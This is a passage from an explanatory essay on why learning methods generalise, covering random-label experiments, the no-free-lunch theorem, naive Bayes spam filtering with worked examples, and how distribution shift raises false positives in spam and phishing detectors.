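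Kahneman and Klein set similar conditions for trusting the intuitive judgements of human experts in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The expert's environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had a chance to learn its regularities through long practice and feedback. Picking individual stocks does not meet the first condition, even if long experience makes the stock picker confident.

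### Fitting labels that mean nothing

In the experiment described in the first section, Zhang and colleagues removed the regularity from a large dataset by randomizing its labels and changed nothing else. Their network fitted the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. With ten equally likely labels and no pattern to learn, the Bayes error is 90%, so no classifier could have been expected to do much better.

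They repeated the test on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. With random labels, a larger network got 95.20% of the training pictures right but only 0.11% of the test pictures, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. With the true labels, and without the usual measures against overfitting, the same kind of network got 59.80% of the test pictures right.

The researchers had not adjusted the training settings to suit random labels, and training took only a few times as long as usual. Networks could even fit labels to pictures made of random noise. Fitting arbitrary labels does not require an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d adjustable weights can fit any labelling of n different inputs, where d is the number of values that describe each input. For their 50,000 small pictures, that is about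 102,000 weights, far fewer than the network in their experiment had.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, until it reached the 90% expected from guessing. The networks were learning whatever pattern remained and memorising the exceptions.

The pictures, the network and the training method stayed the same, so none of them alone can explain why the network did well with the true labels. The labels also had to be related to the pictures in a way that held for new pictures.

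Pictures also contain regularities unrelated to their labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that researchers trained on random labels and then trained further on new pictures. The first stage sometimes helped with the second, because the networks had learned properties of the pictures themselves. In other cases it did harm, because the later layers had become too specialised. A network can therefore still learn something from pictures with random labels, but those labels do not help it predict the label of a new picture.

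### What the theorem implies for real data

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all labellings equally. Wolpert uses this average to compare learning methods, and does not claim that real problems are spread evenly. People disagree about how much the theorem matters once we accept that some labellings are more likely than others.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the no free lunch theorem matters little in practice because real data are highly compressible. They measure compressibility with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. By contrast, almost all sequences of coin tosses are incompressible, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits.

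A spam filter can compress labels. Listing the labels of 1,000 messages takes 1,000 bits, one each. If a rule that takes 100 bits to describe mislabels 6% of the messages, someone who already has the messages can recover all the labels from the rule and a list of its mistakes, which together take about 430 bits. Labels chosen by coin toss would almost never allow such a saving.

Goldblum and colleagues did the same with neural networks, compressing the labels of picture collections and of most of the data tables they tried, so they could rule out with extremely high confidence that these labels were random. They also found that neural networks tend to favour simple patterns. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with short descriptions, and even untrained language models had a similar tendency. Networks designed for pictures did well on tables about advertising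 clicks and airline delays, which have no visual structure. The researchers conclude that many real problems share enough structure for one flexible learner to handle them, without a specially designed method for each.

Wolpert had already responded to an earlier argument of this kind. He wrote that favouring short programs is itself an assumption about which labellings are likely, so a learner that benefits from it is no exception to the theorem. We also can't choose a learner just by showing that real problems are not evenly spread. For example, "spam if the message has an odd number of characters" is a very short rule, but a filter that only records which words appear cannot express it.

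Goldblum and colleagues therefore need both compressible data and their evidence that networks favour the same kind of simplicity. Together, the two findings are a good reason to expect networks to work on many problems. They are evidence that the match Wolpert says is necessary often exists, which does not refute his theorem. That evidence comes from datasets that people chose to collect and label, and Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) suggest in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the way people organise data may account for some of the simple patterns in them.

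### Preferring simple rules without forbidding complex ones

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains how a learner can fit random labels and still do well on real ones. It distinguishes two kinds of inductive bias. A restriction bias excludes some rules, as when a filter can use only single words. A soft inductive bias allows every rule but favors some over others.

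His main example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. The curve is a polynomial, a sum of terms such as w₁x, w₂x² and w₃x³, where the program chooses the weights w. It minimises the mismatch with the data plus a penalty:

penalty = Σ γ<sup>j</sup> w<sub>j</sub>², with γ greater than 1

The penalty grows with the power j. If γ is 2, the penalty on a weight on x<sup>10</sup> is 512 times the penalty on an equal weight on x. When the points lie on a straight line, many complicated curves also pass through them, but the straight line has a lower penalty. The program can still use the higher powers when the points follow a complicated pattern. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of order 15 with an unpenalised one and with a polynomial of order 2. On three problems, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others, whatever the amount of data.

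A spam filter could use the same method by giving a larger penalty to rules that combine words than to rules about single words. It would rely on the word "free" alone until it had seen enough messages like the question about the ten o'clock meeting to justify an exception.

Wilson argues that Zhang and colleagues' results therefore do not require a new theory of generalisation. A polynomial of order 150 with this kind of penalty can also fit pure noise, yet it fits simple data with a simple curve. The weighted bound from the previous section distinguishes the two cases because its margin grows with the length of the shortest description of the fitted rule. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes would almost always need a description of about 166,000 bits, giving a margin of about 107 percentage points, so the bound would guarantee nothing. For a network trained on the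 true labels of the same pictures, Wilson cites a bound that limits the error to 16.6% with at least 95% probability.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling a rule simple does not explain why it works. The length of a description depends on the language, and we can always invent one in which a strange rule is short and "contains 'free'" is long. The bound holds for any language chosen in advance, but the margin is small only if rules that fit the data happen to be short in that language. The choice of language is therefore part of the inductive bias, and we still have to explain why it suits the data.

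*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that learning theory can justify a learning method relative to a set of rules, but cannot show that the set contains a good rule for every problem.

Wilson's argument can be used to check a particular classifier. Once someone has trained and compressed the classifier, the bound limits its error on new cases from the same distribution, without assuming that the world is simple. But Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the bound doesn't explain why the compression succeeded. The explanation has to come from the subject matter, which for spam is what spammers are trying to sell and the words they need to sell it.

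## How a word-counting spam filter learns, and why it worked

A spammer selling mortgages has to mention mortgages, and most people's ordinary mail seldom does. Naive Bayes is a learning method that combines many such small differences into a probability that a message is spam. To train it, a program only has to count how many spam messages and how many legitimate messages contain each word.

### From counts to a decision

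Suppose the training set has 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, and the program has counted four words.

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | 300 | 20 | 15 | 2.708 |
| mortgage | 100 | 5 | 20 | 2.996 |
| thanks | 50 | 400 | 1/8 | −2.079 |
| meeting | 10 | 150 | 1/15 | −2.708 |

The ratio is the word's share of the spam divided by its share of the legitimate mail. "Click" occurs in 30% of the spam and 2% of the legitimate mail, so its ratio is 15. To score a new message, the filter multiplies the ratios of the words it contains:

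odds of spam = base odds × ratio of first word × ratio of second word × …

The base odds are the share of mail that is spam divided by the share that is legitimate. If half the mail is spam, the base odds are 1, and a message with "click" and "mortgage" has odds of 15 × 20 = 300 to 1 of being spam. Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives a probability of 300/301, or 0.997.

Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store. The log-odds of this message are 2.708 + 2.996 = 5.704. The filter marks a message as spam if its probability of being spam is above 0.9, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.197.

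| Words present | Odds of spam | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| click, mortgage | 300 | 0.997 | spam |
| click, mortgage, thanks | 37.5 | 0.974 | spam |
| click | 15 | 0.938 | spam |
| click, thanks | 1.875 | 0.652 | inbox |
| click, thanks, meeting | 0.125 | 0.111 | inbox |

A written rule against "click" would block a colleague's note that said "Thanks, click here for the meeting agenda". The filter delivers it, because the two ordinary words outweigh the suspicious one. (Spammers can exploit this by adding ordinary words to lower a message's score.)

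The threshold depends on λ, which is how many times worse it is to block a legitimate message than to miss a spam. Blocking is worthwhile only when the odds of spam are above λ to 1, so the threshold is 0.9 when λ = 9 and 0.999 when λ = 999. With a threshold of 0.999, even the message with "click" and "mortgage" would reach the inbox.

The base odds matter too. In a mailbox where 88.2% of the mail is spam, they are about 7.5 to 1. This raises the spam probability of the message with "click" and "thanks" from 0.65 to 0.93, so the same threshold now classifies it as spam. Graham explains in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003) that he left the base rate out of his filter because the proportion of spam in his mail changed so much from hour to hour that he thought it worthless as a predictor.

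The filter in the example also ignores the absence of words, which is usually weak evidence. "Mortgage" is missing from 90% of the spam and 99.5% of the legitimate mail, so its absence multiplies the odds of spam by only 0.9. Cormack gives this weakness as the reason spam filters often ignore absent words. Counting the missing "thanks" and "meeting" would raise the odds for the message with "click" and "mortgage" from 300 to about 550, but the probability only from 0.997 to 0.998.

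### Words with few examples or none

Suppose "refinance" occurs in one spam message and no legitimate ones. Its ratio is infinite, so the filter treats any message containing it as certain spam, however many ordinary words the message contains. Domingos and Pazzani (1997) point out in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* that a single zero count wipes out the information from all the other words.

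Smoothing fixes this by adding a small number, typically 1, to both counts. "Refinance" then has a ratio of 2 to 1. A word found in 100 spam messages and no legitimate ones has a ratio of 101 to 1, and a word the filter has never seen has a ratio of 1 to 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. With smoothing, a message with "thanks", "meeting" and "refinance" has a 0.016 probability of being spam instead of 1. Smoothing affects common words less. It lowers the odds for "click" and "mortgage" from 300 to 241, so the rest of the example uses the raw counts.

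Graham solved the same problem by trial and error. He ignored very rare words, kept every word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and gave words he had never seen a probability of 0.4, on the grounds that spam words "tend to be all too familiar". But the fixed limits gave the same probability, 0.99, to a word that had occurred 3 times in his spam and a word that had occurred 1,223 times, neither of which had occurred in his legitimate mail. Adding 1 to the counts would have given them ratios of 4 and 1,224. Graham later made a smaller correction, giving words found only in spam a probability of 0.9999 if they had occurred more than ten times and 0.9998 otherwise.

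### Why a false assumption often does little harm

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if words occur independently within each class. Spam messages that contain "click", for example, would have to be just as likely as other spam to contain "mortgage". In practice, some words tend to appear together. Cormack's example is "sildenafil", the chemical name for Viagra, which is much more common in messages that also mention "Viagra", whether or not they are spam. The method is called naive because it ignores such connections.

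If "lender" occurs in exactly the same messages as "mortgage", it adds no information, but the filter still multiplies the odds by 20 a second time. For a message with both words, it calculates odds of 400 to 1 when the correct odds are 20 to 1. These odds correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.952. Both are above the 0.9 threshold, so the filter still makes the right decision.

The extra factor changes the decision only if it moves the message across the threshold. If the message also contains "thanks", the correct odds of spam are 2.5 to 1, a probability of 0.71, and the message should go to the inbox. The filter instead calculates odds of 50 to 1, a probability of 0.98, and blocks it.

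Domingos and Pazzani analysed a general case of this kind, with two equally common classes and three features, one of them an exact copy of another. Let p be the probability of the first class given the copied feature alone, and q its probability given the remaining feature alone. The best possible classifier chooses the first class when

q > 1 − p

and naive Bayes chooses it when

q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

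The two rules disagree for just under 10% of the possible combinations of p and q. For the rest, naive Bayes chooses the right class even though it counts one feature twice. Domingos and Pazzani also describe a case with a true probability of 0.51 and an estimated probability of 0.99. The estimate is very poor, but a classifier that picks the more probable class still picks the right one.

They then compared naive Bayes with three learners that were more elaborate, using 28 datasets. Naive Bayes averaged 79.1% accuracy, and the others averaged between 76.2% and 77.6%. The features in many of these datasets clearly depended on one another, but the strength of the dependence barely predicted how naive Bayes would do against the other methods.

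These findings apply to choosing the more probable class, which means a threshold of 0.5. A spam filter needs a higher threshold, and errors in the probabilities matter more at that level. If a message has a 0.51 probability of being spam but the filter estimates 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 would wrongly block it. This happened to Graham after he changed his filter to treat capitalised words as separate from lower-case ones. The filter blocked a legitimate message from Egypt written entirely in capitals, because it counted each capitalised word as further evidence of a Nigerian scam. Graham observed that the capitals were one feature of the message, not one for each word.

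A filter could instead average the words' log-odds rather than add them. Averaging gives the correct odds of 20 to 1 for "mortgage" and "lender", but only about 17 to 1 for "click" and "mortgage", which should be 300 to 1 if those two words are independent. Cormack notes that words are usually neither fully independent nor fully redundant. Logistic regression, a related method, learns a weight for each word from the training data, so it can give less weight to words whose evidence overlaps.

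### The first published tests

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues at Stanford University and Microsoft tested naive Bayes on real mail in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998). They used 1,789 messages, 1,578 of them junk, training the filter on the first 1,538 and testing it on the 251 that arrived afterwards. The filter used the 500 features that best distinguished junk from legitimate mail, and it marked a message as junk only if it estimated the probability of junk to be above 99.9%.

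The researchers tried three sets of features. The first contained only words. The second added about 35 phrases, such as "only $" and "be over 21". The third added about 20 other properties, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu", whether the message had an attachment and what time it arrived (most junk came at night).

| Features | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
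| Words | 94.3% | 6.6% | 97.1% |
| Words and phrases | 94.3% | 5.3% | 97.6% |
| Words, phrases and other properties | 98.3% | 0% | 100% |

The other properties helped far more than the phrases, and the researchers had thought of most of them in one short meeting. But judging by the percentages, only 76 of the test messages were legitimate. With so few, the filter could produce no false positives in the test and still have a true false-positive rate as high as 3.9%.

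In a further experiment with a small training set, Sahami and colleagues divided the junk into pornographic and other junk, expecting the filter to learn each kind better. Instead, recall fell from 94.2% to 77.0%. They thought this was mainly because the filter now had to estimate more numbers, with fewer messages for each.

The legitimate messages in these collections were ones people had chosen to keep, so Sahami and colleagues also tried the filter on one user's whole mail stream. They trained it on 2,593 messages from the previous year and tested it on the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a forwarded spam message that began "Check out this spam", and the other two were news stories the user did not consider important.

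This test also shows how inaccurate the probabilities could be. If they had been accurate, fewer than one in a thousand blocked messages would have been legitimate, but 3 of the 39 were. Words that depend on one another are a likely cause, although the week's mail may also have differed from the previous year's.

Sahami and colleagues concluded that the filter was practical for commercial use. Cormack, looking back ten years later, thought its error rate too high to be useful. Which view is right depends on how bad it is to lose a legitimate message. The filter cut the user's junk messages from 45 to 9 but lost 3 legitimate ones, so it was worth having if losing a legitimate message was less than 12 times as bad as receiving a junk one. It meets that condition when this ratio, λ, is 9, but is far from meeting it when λ is 999, the value for which its threshold would have been right.

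### Graham's filter

Graham's 2002 essay made the method popular among programmers. He used about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages from his own mail. His program split each message into words and similar strings, including those in the headers, which record the sender and the route the message took. It then combined the 15 spam probabilities furthest from 0.5 and marked the message as spam if the result was above 0.9.

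Graham counted each occurrence of a word in legitimate mail twice, so that the filter would mistake less of that mail for spam. In the running example, this would halve the ratios for "click" and "mortgage" to 7.5 and 10, so the odds would fall from 300 to 75. The filter would still classify the message as spam, but borderline messages would be more likely to reach the inbox.

Graham's earlier search for "click" alone had caught 79.7% of his spam and 1.2% of his legitimate mail, a ratio of about 66, compared with 15 in the running example. Combining many words did much better, missing fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocking no legitimate mail. He said the exact threshold hardly mattered because few messages had probabilities in the middle of the range. One would expect such extreme probabilities from a method that counts overlapping evidence several times.

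The essay does not describe a separate test set, so it is hard to know how much the result depended on messages the filter had already counted. Graham's follow-up gives results for new mail. In the month to 10 January 2003, 4 of the roughly 1,750 spam messages he received got through. Over a longer period, the filter blocked 5 of about 7,740 legitimate messages, or 0.06%. By the usual calculation for rare events, the true rate could have been between 0.02% and 0.15%. Graham said the figure could not be trusted. He had also left out several blocked messages that he considered neither spam nor properly his, such as two sent to him because of a mistyped address.

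Graham's filter did much better than Pantel and Lin's 1998 filter, which caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. They had trained theirs on only 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages, but Graham thought it mattered more that they had ignored the headers. He later found that it also helped to record where a word appeared. "Free" had a spam probability of 0.98 in a subject line but only 0.65 in the body of a message.

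His sample was also unusually easy. Graham wrote programs in the language Lisp, and the word "Lisp" occurred often in his legitimate mail and never in his spam, so its presence was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. He considered this an advantage of the method, since he wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own mail. That is a fair defence of the figures as a description of his own mailbox, but they cannot show how well the filter would work for a mortgage broker, whose customers and spammers use many of the same words.

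Later tests covered more people. Cormack reports results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations in which filters processed messages in order and received the correct label after each one. On a collection of about 92,000 messages, which included the stored mail of 150 executives at the energy company Enron, the learned part of SpamAssassin gave a random legitimate message a higher spam score than a random spam message about 0.06% of the time. On another collection, the mail of a single person, the figure was 0.15% for the learned part and 0.80% for SpamAssassin's written rules.

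This is much better evidence than one programmer's mailbox, but it supports counting words more than it supports naive Bayes. Many filters described as Bayesian, including SpamAssassin's, combined the word scores by a kind of averaging instead of multiplying the ratios. The evaluation also favored the filters because it assumed that users correct every mistake immediately, which few do.

The method reached ordinary users as well. Mozilla added basic junk-mail classification to its mail program early in the development of version 1.3.

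### Where the regularity came from

The counts were useful because the way spammers made money led them to keep using the same words in new spam as in old.

Spammers sent their messages in bulk. Cormack estimates that spam can be profitable even if only one recipient in ten thousand, or fewer, responds. Sending a message costs almost nothing, so it is more profitable to send more messages than to choose recipients carefully. A filter that has counted the words in some copies of a message is therefore likely to recognize the rest. In the ideal case, if users shared their spam reports, only the first of n copies would get through, a miss rate of 1/n. Spammers commonly make small changes to each copy, which defeats a filter that looks for exact duplicates but leaves most of the word counts unchanged.

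Recipients also had to be able to read the pitch and find it tempting. By Graham's figures, at best 15 people in a million responded to spam, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue, so spammers had little room to make their offers duller. He was struck by how little of the language spammers used. None of his 4,000 spam messages contained the word "describe", for example.

Finally, spam had to give the recipient a way to respond. Graham expected that filters would eventually force spammers to send a neutral sentence followed by a link, and one of the four messages that got past his filter was like this. If the link is new and the headers look innocent, a word-counting filter has no evidence that the message is spam. Some spammers avoid links and instead include an odd phrase, such as Cormack's example "platypus race", hoping that curious readers will search for it and find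 the spammer's page or advertisement. But once a filter has counted a few messages with the phrase, its rarity makes it strong evidence of spam.

Legitimate mail also has regularities. People write repeatedly to the same colleagues about the same work, which is why "thanks" and "meeting" are evidence that a message is legitimate. The filter struggled most where the vocabularies of spam and legitimate mail overlapped. Graham had trouble with messages that seemed to come from women inviting him to chat, because they used the words of ordinary personal mail, and with offers of contract programming from companies in countries such as Bulgaria, because they used the words of his own work.

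Word counts also have to come from reliable labels, since a sender who can influence the training mail can corrupt the counts. Partly for such reasons, providers have long used other evidence too. By 2008, filters were consulting shared lists of computers known to send spam, and several major providers had deployed sender authentication, which helps verify the domain a message claims to come from. Learning methods had also improved. On the Enron collection, the best filters that learned from sequences of four characters instead of whole words misranked a random pair of one spam and one legitimate message about 0.01% of the time. Large providers still use learned models, such as the one in Exchange Online that mistook Adobe's emails for spam in 2025.

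## When the training mail differs from the mail to be filtered

Graham trained his filter on his own mail, and the filters in the TREC evaluations received the correct label after every message. Few new filters start with either advantage. An organisation that installs one usually has no labelled mail of its own, so it relies on counts from other people's messages. Its mail may differ from theirs on the first day, before any spammer has reacted to the filter.

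### Three kinds of mismatch

We can split the probability of a message with features x and label y in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

In the first line, P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) is how often a set of features occurs in spam or in legitimate mail. In the second line, P(x) is how common that set of features is in all mail, and P(y | x) is the chance that a message with those features is spam. Each kind of distribution shift changes one of these terms and leaves another unchanged.

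- Base-rate shift changes P(y) but not P(x | y). Two colleagues get the same kinds of spam, but one has her address on the company website and gets fifty times as much of it.
- Covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y | x) ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). A filter moved from a university to a hospital meets more appointment reminders and fewer seminar notices, but any given message deserves the same label in both places.
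- Concept shift changes P(y | x). An invitation to a linguistics conference may be welcome to a linguist and spam to a hospital accountant.

The kind of shift can depend on which features the filter records. Suppose a mortgage broker installs the word-counting filter from the running example, and "mortgage" appears in 40% of her legitimate mail, compared with 0.5% of the legitimate mail in the training set. The word's ratio should then be 1/4, but the filter still uses 20. For a message with "click" and "mortgage", the correct odds of spam are 3.75 to 1, a probability of 0.79, so the message belongs in the inbox, but the filter calculates odds of 300 to 1 and blocks it. Someone who read the whole message would give it the same label in any office, so for that person this is covariate shift. The filter records only four words, and the chance of spam given those words has changed, so for the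 filter this is concept shift.

### A limit on the error in a new place

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, worked out how much worse a rule can do when it moves. For any rule h in the set that the program chooses from:

new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + d + J

The old error is h's error on mail like the training mail. The term d measures how much the two streams of mail differ in ways that affect these rules. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new mail, and d is the largest difference between those fractions for any pair. The term J is the smallest sum of errors on the old and new mail that any single rule achieves, so it is small only if some rule works well on both.

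The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule that achieves J.

1. On the new mail, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
2. They disagree on the new mail at most d more often than on the old mail.
3. On the old mail, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives h's old error, d, and both of h*'s errors, which together are J.

Suppose the old mail is the ten messages from the first table, and the program can choose only between the one-word rule (spam if it contains "free") and the two-word rule (spam if it contains "free" but not "meeting"). Each rule mislabels one of the ten messages. They disagree on messages that contain both words, which make up 20% of the old mail. A firm that rents out meeting rooms then installs the filter. Half of its messages contain both words ("Is the meeting room free on Friday?"), all of these are legitimate,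 and both rules label the other half correctly. The disagreement rises from 20% to 50%, so d is 30 percentage points. The two-word rule has an error of 10% on the old mail and 0% on the new, so J is 10 percentage points.

For the one-word rule, the limit is 10 + 30 + 10 = 50%, and the rule gets exactly that share of the firm's mail wrong. The limit is a worst case, and a rule can do much better. The two-word rule also has a limit of 50% but makes no mistakes on the firm's mail.

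The firm could estimate d before anyone labels a message, because counting disagreements does not require labels. Without labelled mail of its own, however, it can't estimate J and has to assume that some rule works on both sets of mail. Concept shift can make that assumption false.

### Correcting for the base rate

Base-rate shift is the easiest kind to calculate. Suppose a filter has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, and both stay the same wherever it goes. Its precision still depends on how much of the mail is spam. For 10,000 messages:

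| Share of mail that is spam | Spam caught | Legitimate messages blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7,920 | 20 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 1% | 99 | 99 | 50% |

In the last mailbox, half of what the filter blocks is legitimate.

The base rate can also change which of two filters is better. Fawcett warns that a classifier that beats another on a collection with 80% spam may lose to it on one with 40%. Suppose one filter has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, while a second has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Suppose also that a missed spam counts as 1 penalty point and a blocked legitimate message as 9. At 80% spam, the first filter gets 26 points for every 1,000 messages and the second about 44. At 40% spam, the first gets 58 and the second about 31.

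A naive Bayes filter is easy to correct when only the base rate of spam changes. The odds it computes for a message include the base odds as a factor, so we divide by the old base odds and multiply by the new ones.

The filter in the running example learned from equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, so its base odds of spam were 1. In a mailbox with one spam for every nine legitimate messages, the base odds are 1/9, and the odds for a message with "click" and "mortgage" fall from 300 to about 33.

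| Words present | Odds before correction | Odds after correction | Probability of spam | Decision at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click, mortgage | 300 | 33.3 | 0.971 | spam |
| click, mortgage, thanks | 37.5 | 4.2 | 0.806 | inbox |
| click | 15 | 1.7 | 0.625 | inbox |

The uncorrected filter would block all three kinds of message, although about one in five of the second kind and three in eight of the third are legitimate.

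To make the correction, someone has to know the new base rate. If recall and the false positive rate carry over, the share of mail that the filter marks as spam is enough to work it out:

base rate = (share marked − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If the filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate marks 10.8% of the mail as spam, the base rate is 9.8/98, or 10%. This correction depends on legitimate mail looking the same as before. If the filter instead blocked 5% of the legitimate mail in this mailbox, and 10% of the mail were still spam, it would mark 14.4% of the mail, and the formula would wrongly give a base rate of 13.7%.

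### Why research collections mislead

Because legitimate mail is private, researchers struggle to get a representative sample of it. Fawcett writes that some disguise their own mail, while others use public messages instead. Spambase, for example, contains word frequencies in place of its creators' original messages, which makes it hard for anyone else to test other features. The 2,412 legitimate messages in Ling-Spam, a widely used collection, are public discussions from one moderated linguistics mailing list. A filter trained on them could treat "syntax" as a sign of legitimate mail, much as classifiers trained on Spambase treat "george".

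Fawcett reported that other researchers doubted whether such messages resembled the mail most people receive, but he left open how much it mattered.

The base rates of research collections are no better as a guide. The lowest that Fawcett cites, 16.6%, matches Ling-Spam, in which 481 of the 2,893 messages are spam. The highest, 88.2%, matches the collection that Sahami and colleagues used.

Archives of spam are also biased. Fawcett points out that the people who keep them often run whole websites and may pool several mailboxes. These can include "admin" and "webmaster" addresses, which people believe get more spam than average, and addresses that the owner planted to attract spam.

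### Users can report only what they see

When an organisation starts to label its own mail, an older filter may already be sending some messages to a quarantine folder that nobody opens. Users then won't report the spam in that folder or rescue the legitimate mail.

Suppose the 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages of the running example arrive while a written rule quarantines everything that contains "click". Users see 700 spam and 980 legitimate messages, none of which contains the word. A new filter trained on those messages learns nothing about "click". If the organisation then switches off the written rule, "click" no longer counts as evidence of spam, although it occurs in 30% of the spam.

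It could instead count everything in quarantine as spam. This adds the 300 real spam messages but also the 20 legitimate ones, so "click" appears to occur in 320 spam messages and no legitimate ones. With smoothing, its ratio is about 308 instead of 15, and the new filter repeats the old rule's mistakes while assigning those messages much higher spam scores. To avoid both errors, someone has to label a random sample of all incoming mail, including quarantined mail.

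People also choose what to report. For *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 76,577 spam text messages from screenshots that people had posted on Twitter and on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The sample was large and varied, but it included only spam that had annoyed someone enough to post it. People don't post complaints about ordinary messages, so the researchers had only 7,717 legitimate texts, taken from two public collections released in 2012 and 2015.

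A classifier trained on 80% of the messages, including some older spam, had a recall of 99.53% and a precision of 99.28% on the rest. It also blocked 7.49% of the legitimate messages, but this hardly affected its precision because about 91% of the test messages were spam.

Li and colleagues then made a balanced test by adding ordinary tweets as legitimate text. A classifier trained on the original messages marked 70.79% of the legitimate texts as spam. When they added tweets to the training set as well, the false positive rate fell to 0.74%, while recall fell from 99.17% to 96.42%. When they instead gave mistakes on the rarer class more weight during training, which added no new kinds of legitimate message, the false positive rate rose to 84.41%.

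The fall from 70.79% to 0.74% overstates the benefit for text messages. If the balanced set had equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, about nine in ten of the legitimate ones were tweets, and the researchers had added tweets to the training set too. On the original test, where all the legitimate messages were real text messages, adding tweets cut the false positive rate from 7.49% to 4.25%, which is still a useful improvement given that tweets are very easy to collect.

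The first classifier's high recall is also weak evidence that it learned much about spam, because a classifier that labels seven in ten ordinary texts as spam will catch most spam anyway.

### Which side of the mail has changed?

In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new attacks from that of new legitimate mail. They studied detectors for phishing, which is mail that tricks people into giving away passwords or money. In their scenario, an organisation will accept a false positive rate of 1% but has no labelled legitimate mail. It therefore trains a detector on a public collection and sets the threshold so that 1% of the legitimate messages in that collection score above it.

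The researchers did this with three older sources of legitimate mail and then applied the detectors to DataPhish 2025, a newer collection. One detector used word frequencies, and another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text's meaning. The researchers designed the third, CyberCane, themselves. The table gives the false positive rates on the new mail.

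| Source of legitimate training mail | Word frequencies | Embeddings | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin collection (2002) | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| CEAS, broad mail traffic (2008) | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

At a rate of 20%, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would have about 2,000 false alarms instead of the 100 it had planned for. Even when Hakim and colleagues set the threshold above the score of every legitimate message they had held back from the SpamAssassin collection, the best conventional detector blocked 8.9% of the new legitimate mail.

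Two further experiments showed that the false positives came from changing the source of the legitimate mail. In the first, the legitimate mail came from the same source in training and testing, and only the phishing changed, from messages written by people to messages rewritten by language models. No detector's false positive rate rose above 1.2%. In the second, the phishing came from one collection throughout, while the legitimate mail came from one of the three older sources in training and another in testing. In four of the six combinations, the better conventional detector blocked between 7.6% and 58.4% of the legitimate mail.

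The detectors could still tell phishing from legitimate mail. One gave a random phishing message in the new collection a higher score than a random legitimate one 98.9% of the time. The threshold was in the wrong place, as it was for the malicious-email detectors in *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications*.

The running example can fail in the same way. The odds that a colleague's note with "click" and "thanks" is spam are 1.875 to 1, and the filter sends it to the inbox. In an office where everyone writes "cheers" instead of "thanks", "click" is the only one of those two words left in the note, so the odds rise to 15 to 1 and the filter blocks it. The filter still ranks the note below a spam message with "click" and "mortgage", which has odds of 300 to 1. A threshold between 15 and 300 would separate the two messages, but nobody can choose it without seeing some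 of that office's mail.

CyberCane reduces the problem by leaving legitimate mail out of the score, so that it affects only the threshold. For each email, the system finds the three most similar known phishing messages. The main part of the score is 0.65 times the highest similarity plus 0.35 times the average of the three, and simple written rules can raise the score. This design makes sense if one phishing campaign reaches many organisations while ordinary mail differs between them.

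With the SpamAssassin collection, CyberCane's lower false positive rate came with lower recall. It caught 86.4% of the phishing, compared with 98.2% for word frequencies and 99.7% for embeddings. It still blocked more than five times as much legitimate mail as intended, and with Ling-Spam it was no more usable than the others. When the researchers used the same scoring rule with word frequencies instead of embeddings, the false positive rate was 4.5% and recall was 79.8%. The embeddings therefore helped catch more phishing, but the lower false positive rate came from leaving out the legitimate mail.

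Hakim and colleagues also tried to correct the thresholds with unlabelled mail, which an organisation has from the start. They assumed that the scores of incoming mail form two groups, treated the lower group as legitimate and set the threshold from it. On DataPhish, this lowered CyberCane's false positive rate to 0.3%, but recall fell to 62%. The conventional detectors trained with SpamAssassin or CEAS mail still blocked 5% to 10% of legitimate messages. The method worked much better on the older collections, where the best conventional detector blocked between 0.2% and 3.4% of legitimate messages. Setting thresholds from the true share of phishing in the new mail cannot correct for scores that have shifted because the legitimate mail is different, and on DataPhish every detector still blocked between 5.5% and 8.5% of legitimate messages.

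The best remedy is a sample of the organisation's own legitimate mail. When Hakim and colleagues trained, calibrated and tested the conventional detectors on the same collection, their false positive rates were between 0.8% and 1.6%, and the best detector caught more phishing than CyberCane.

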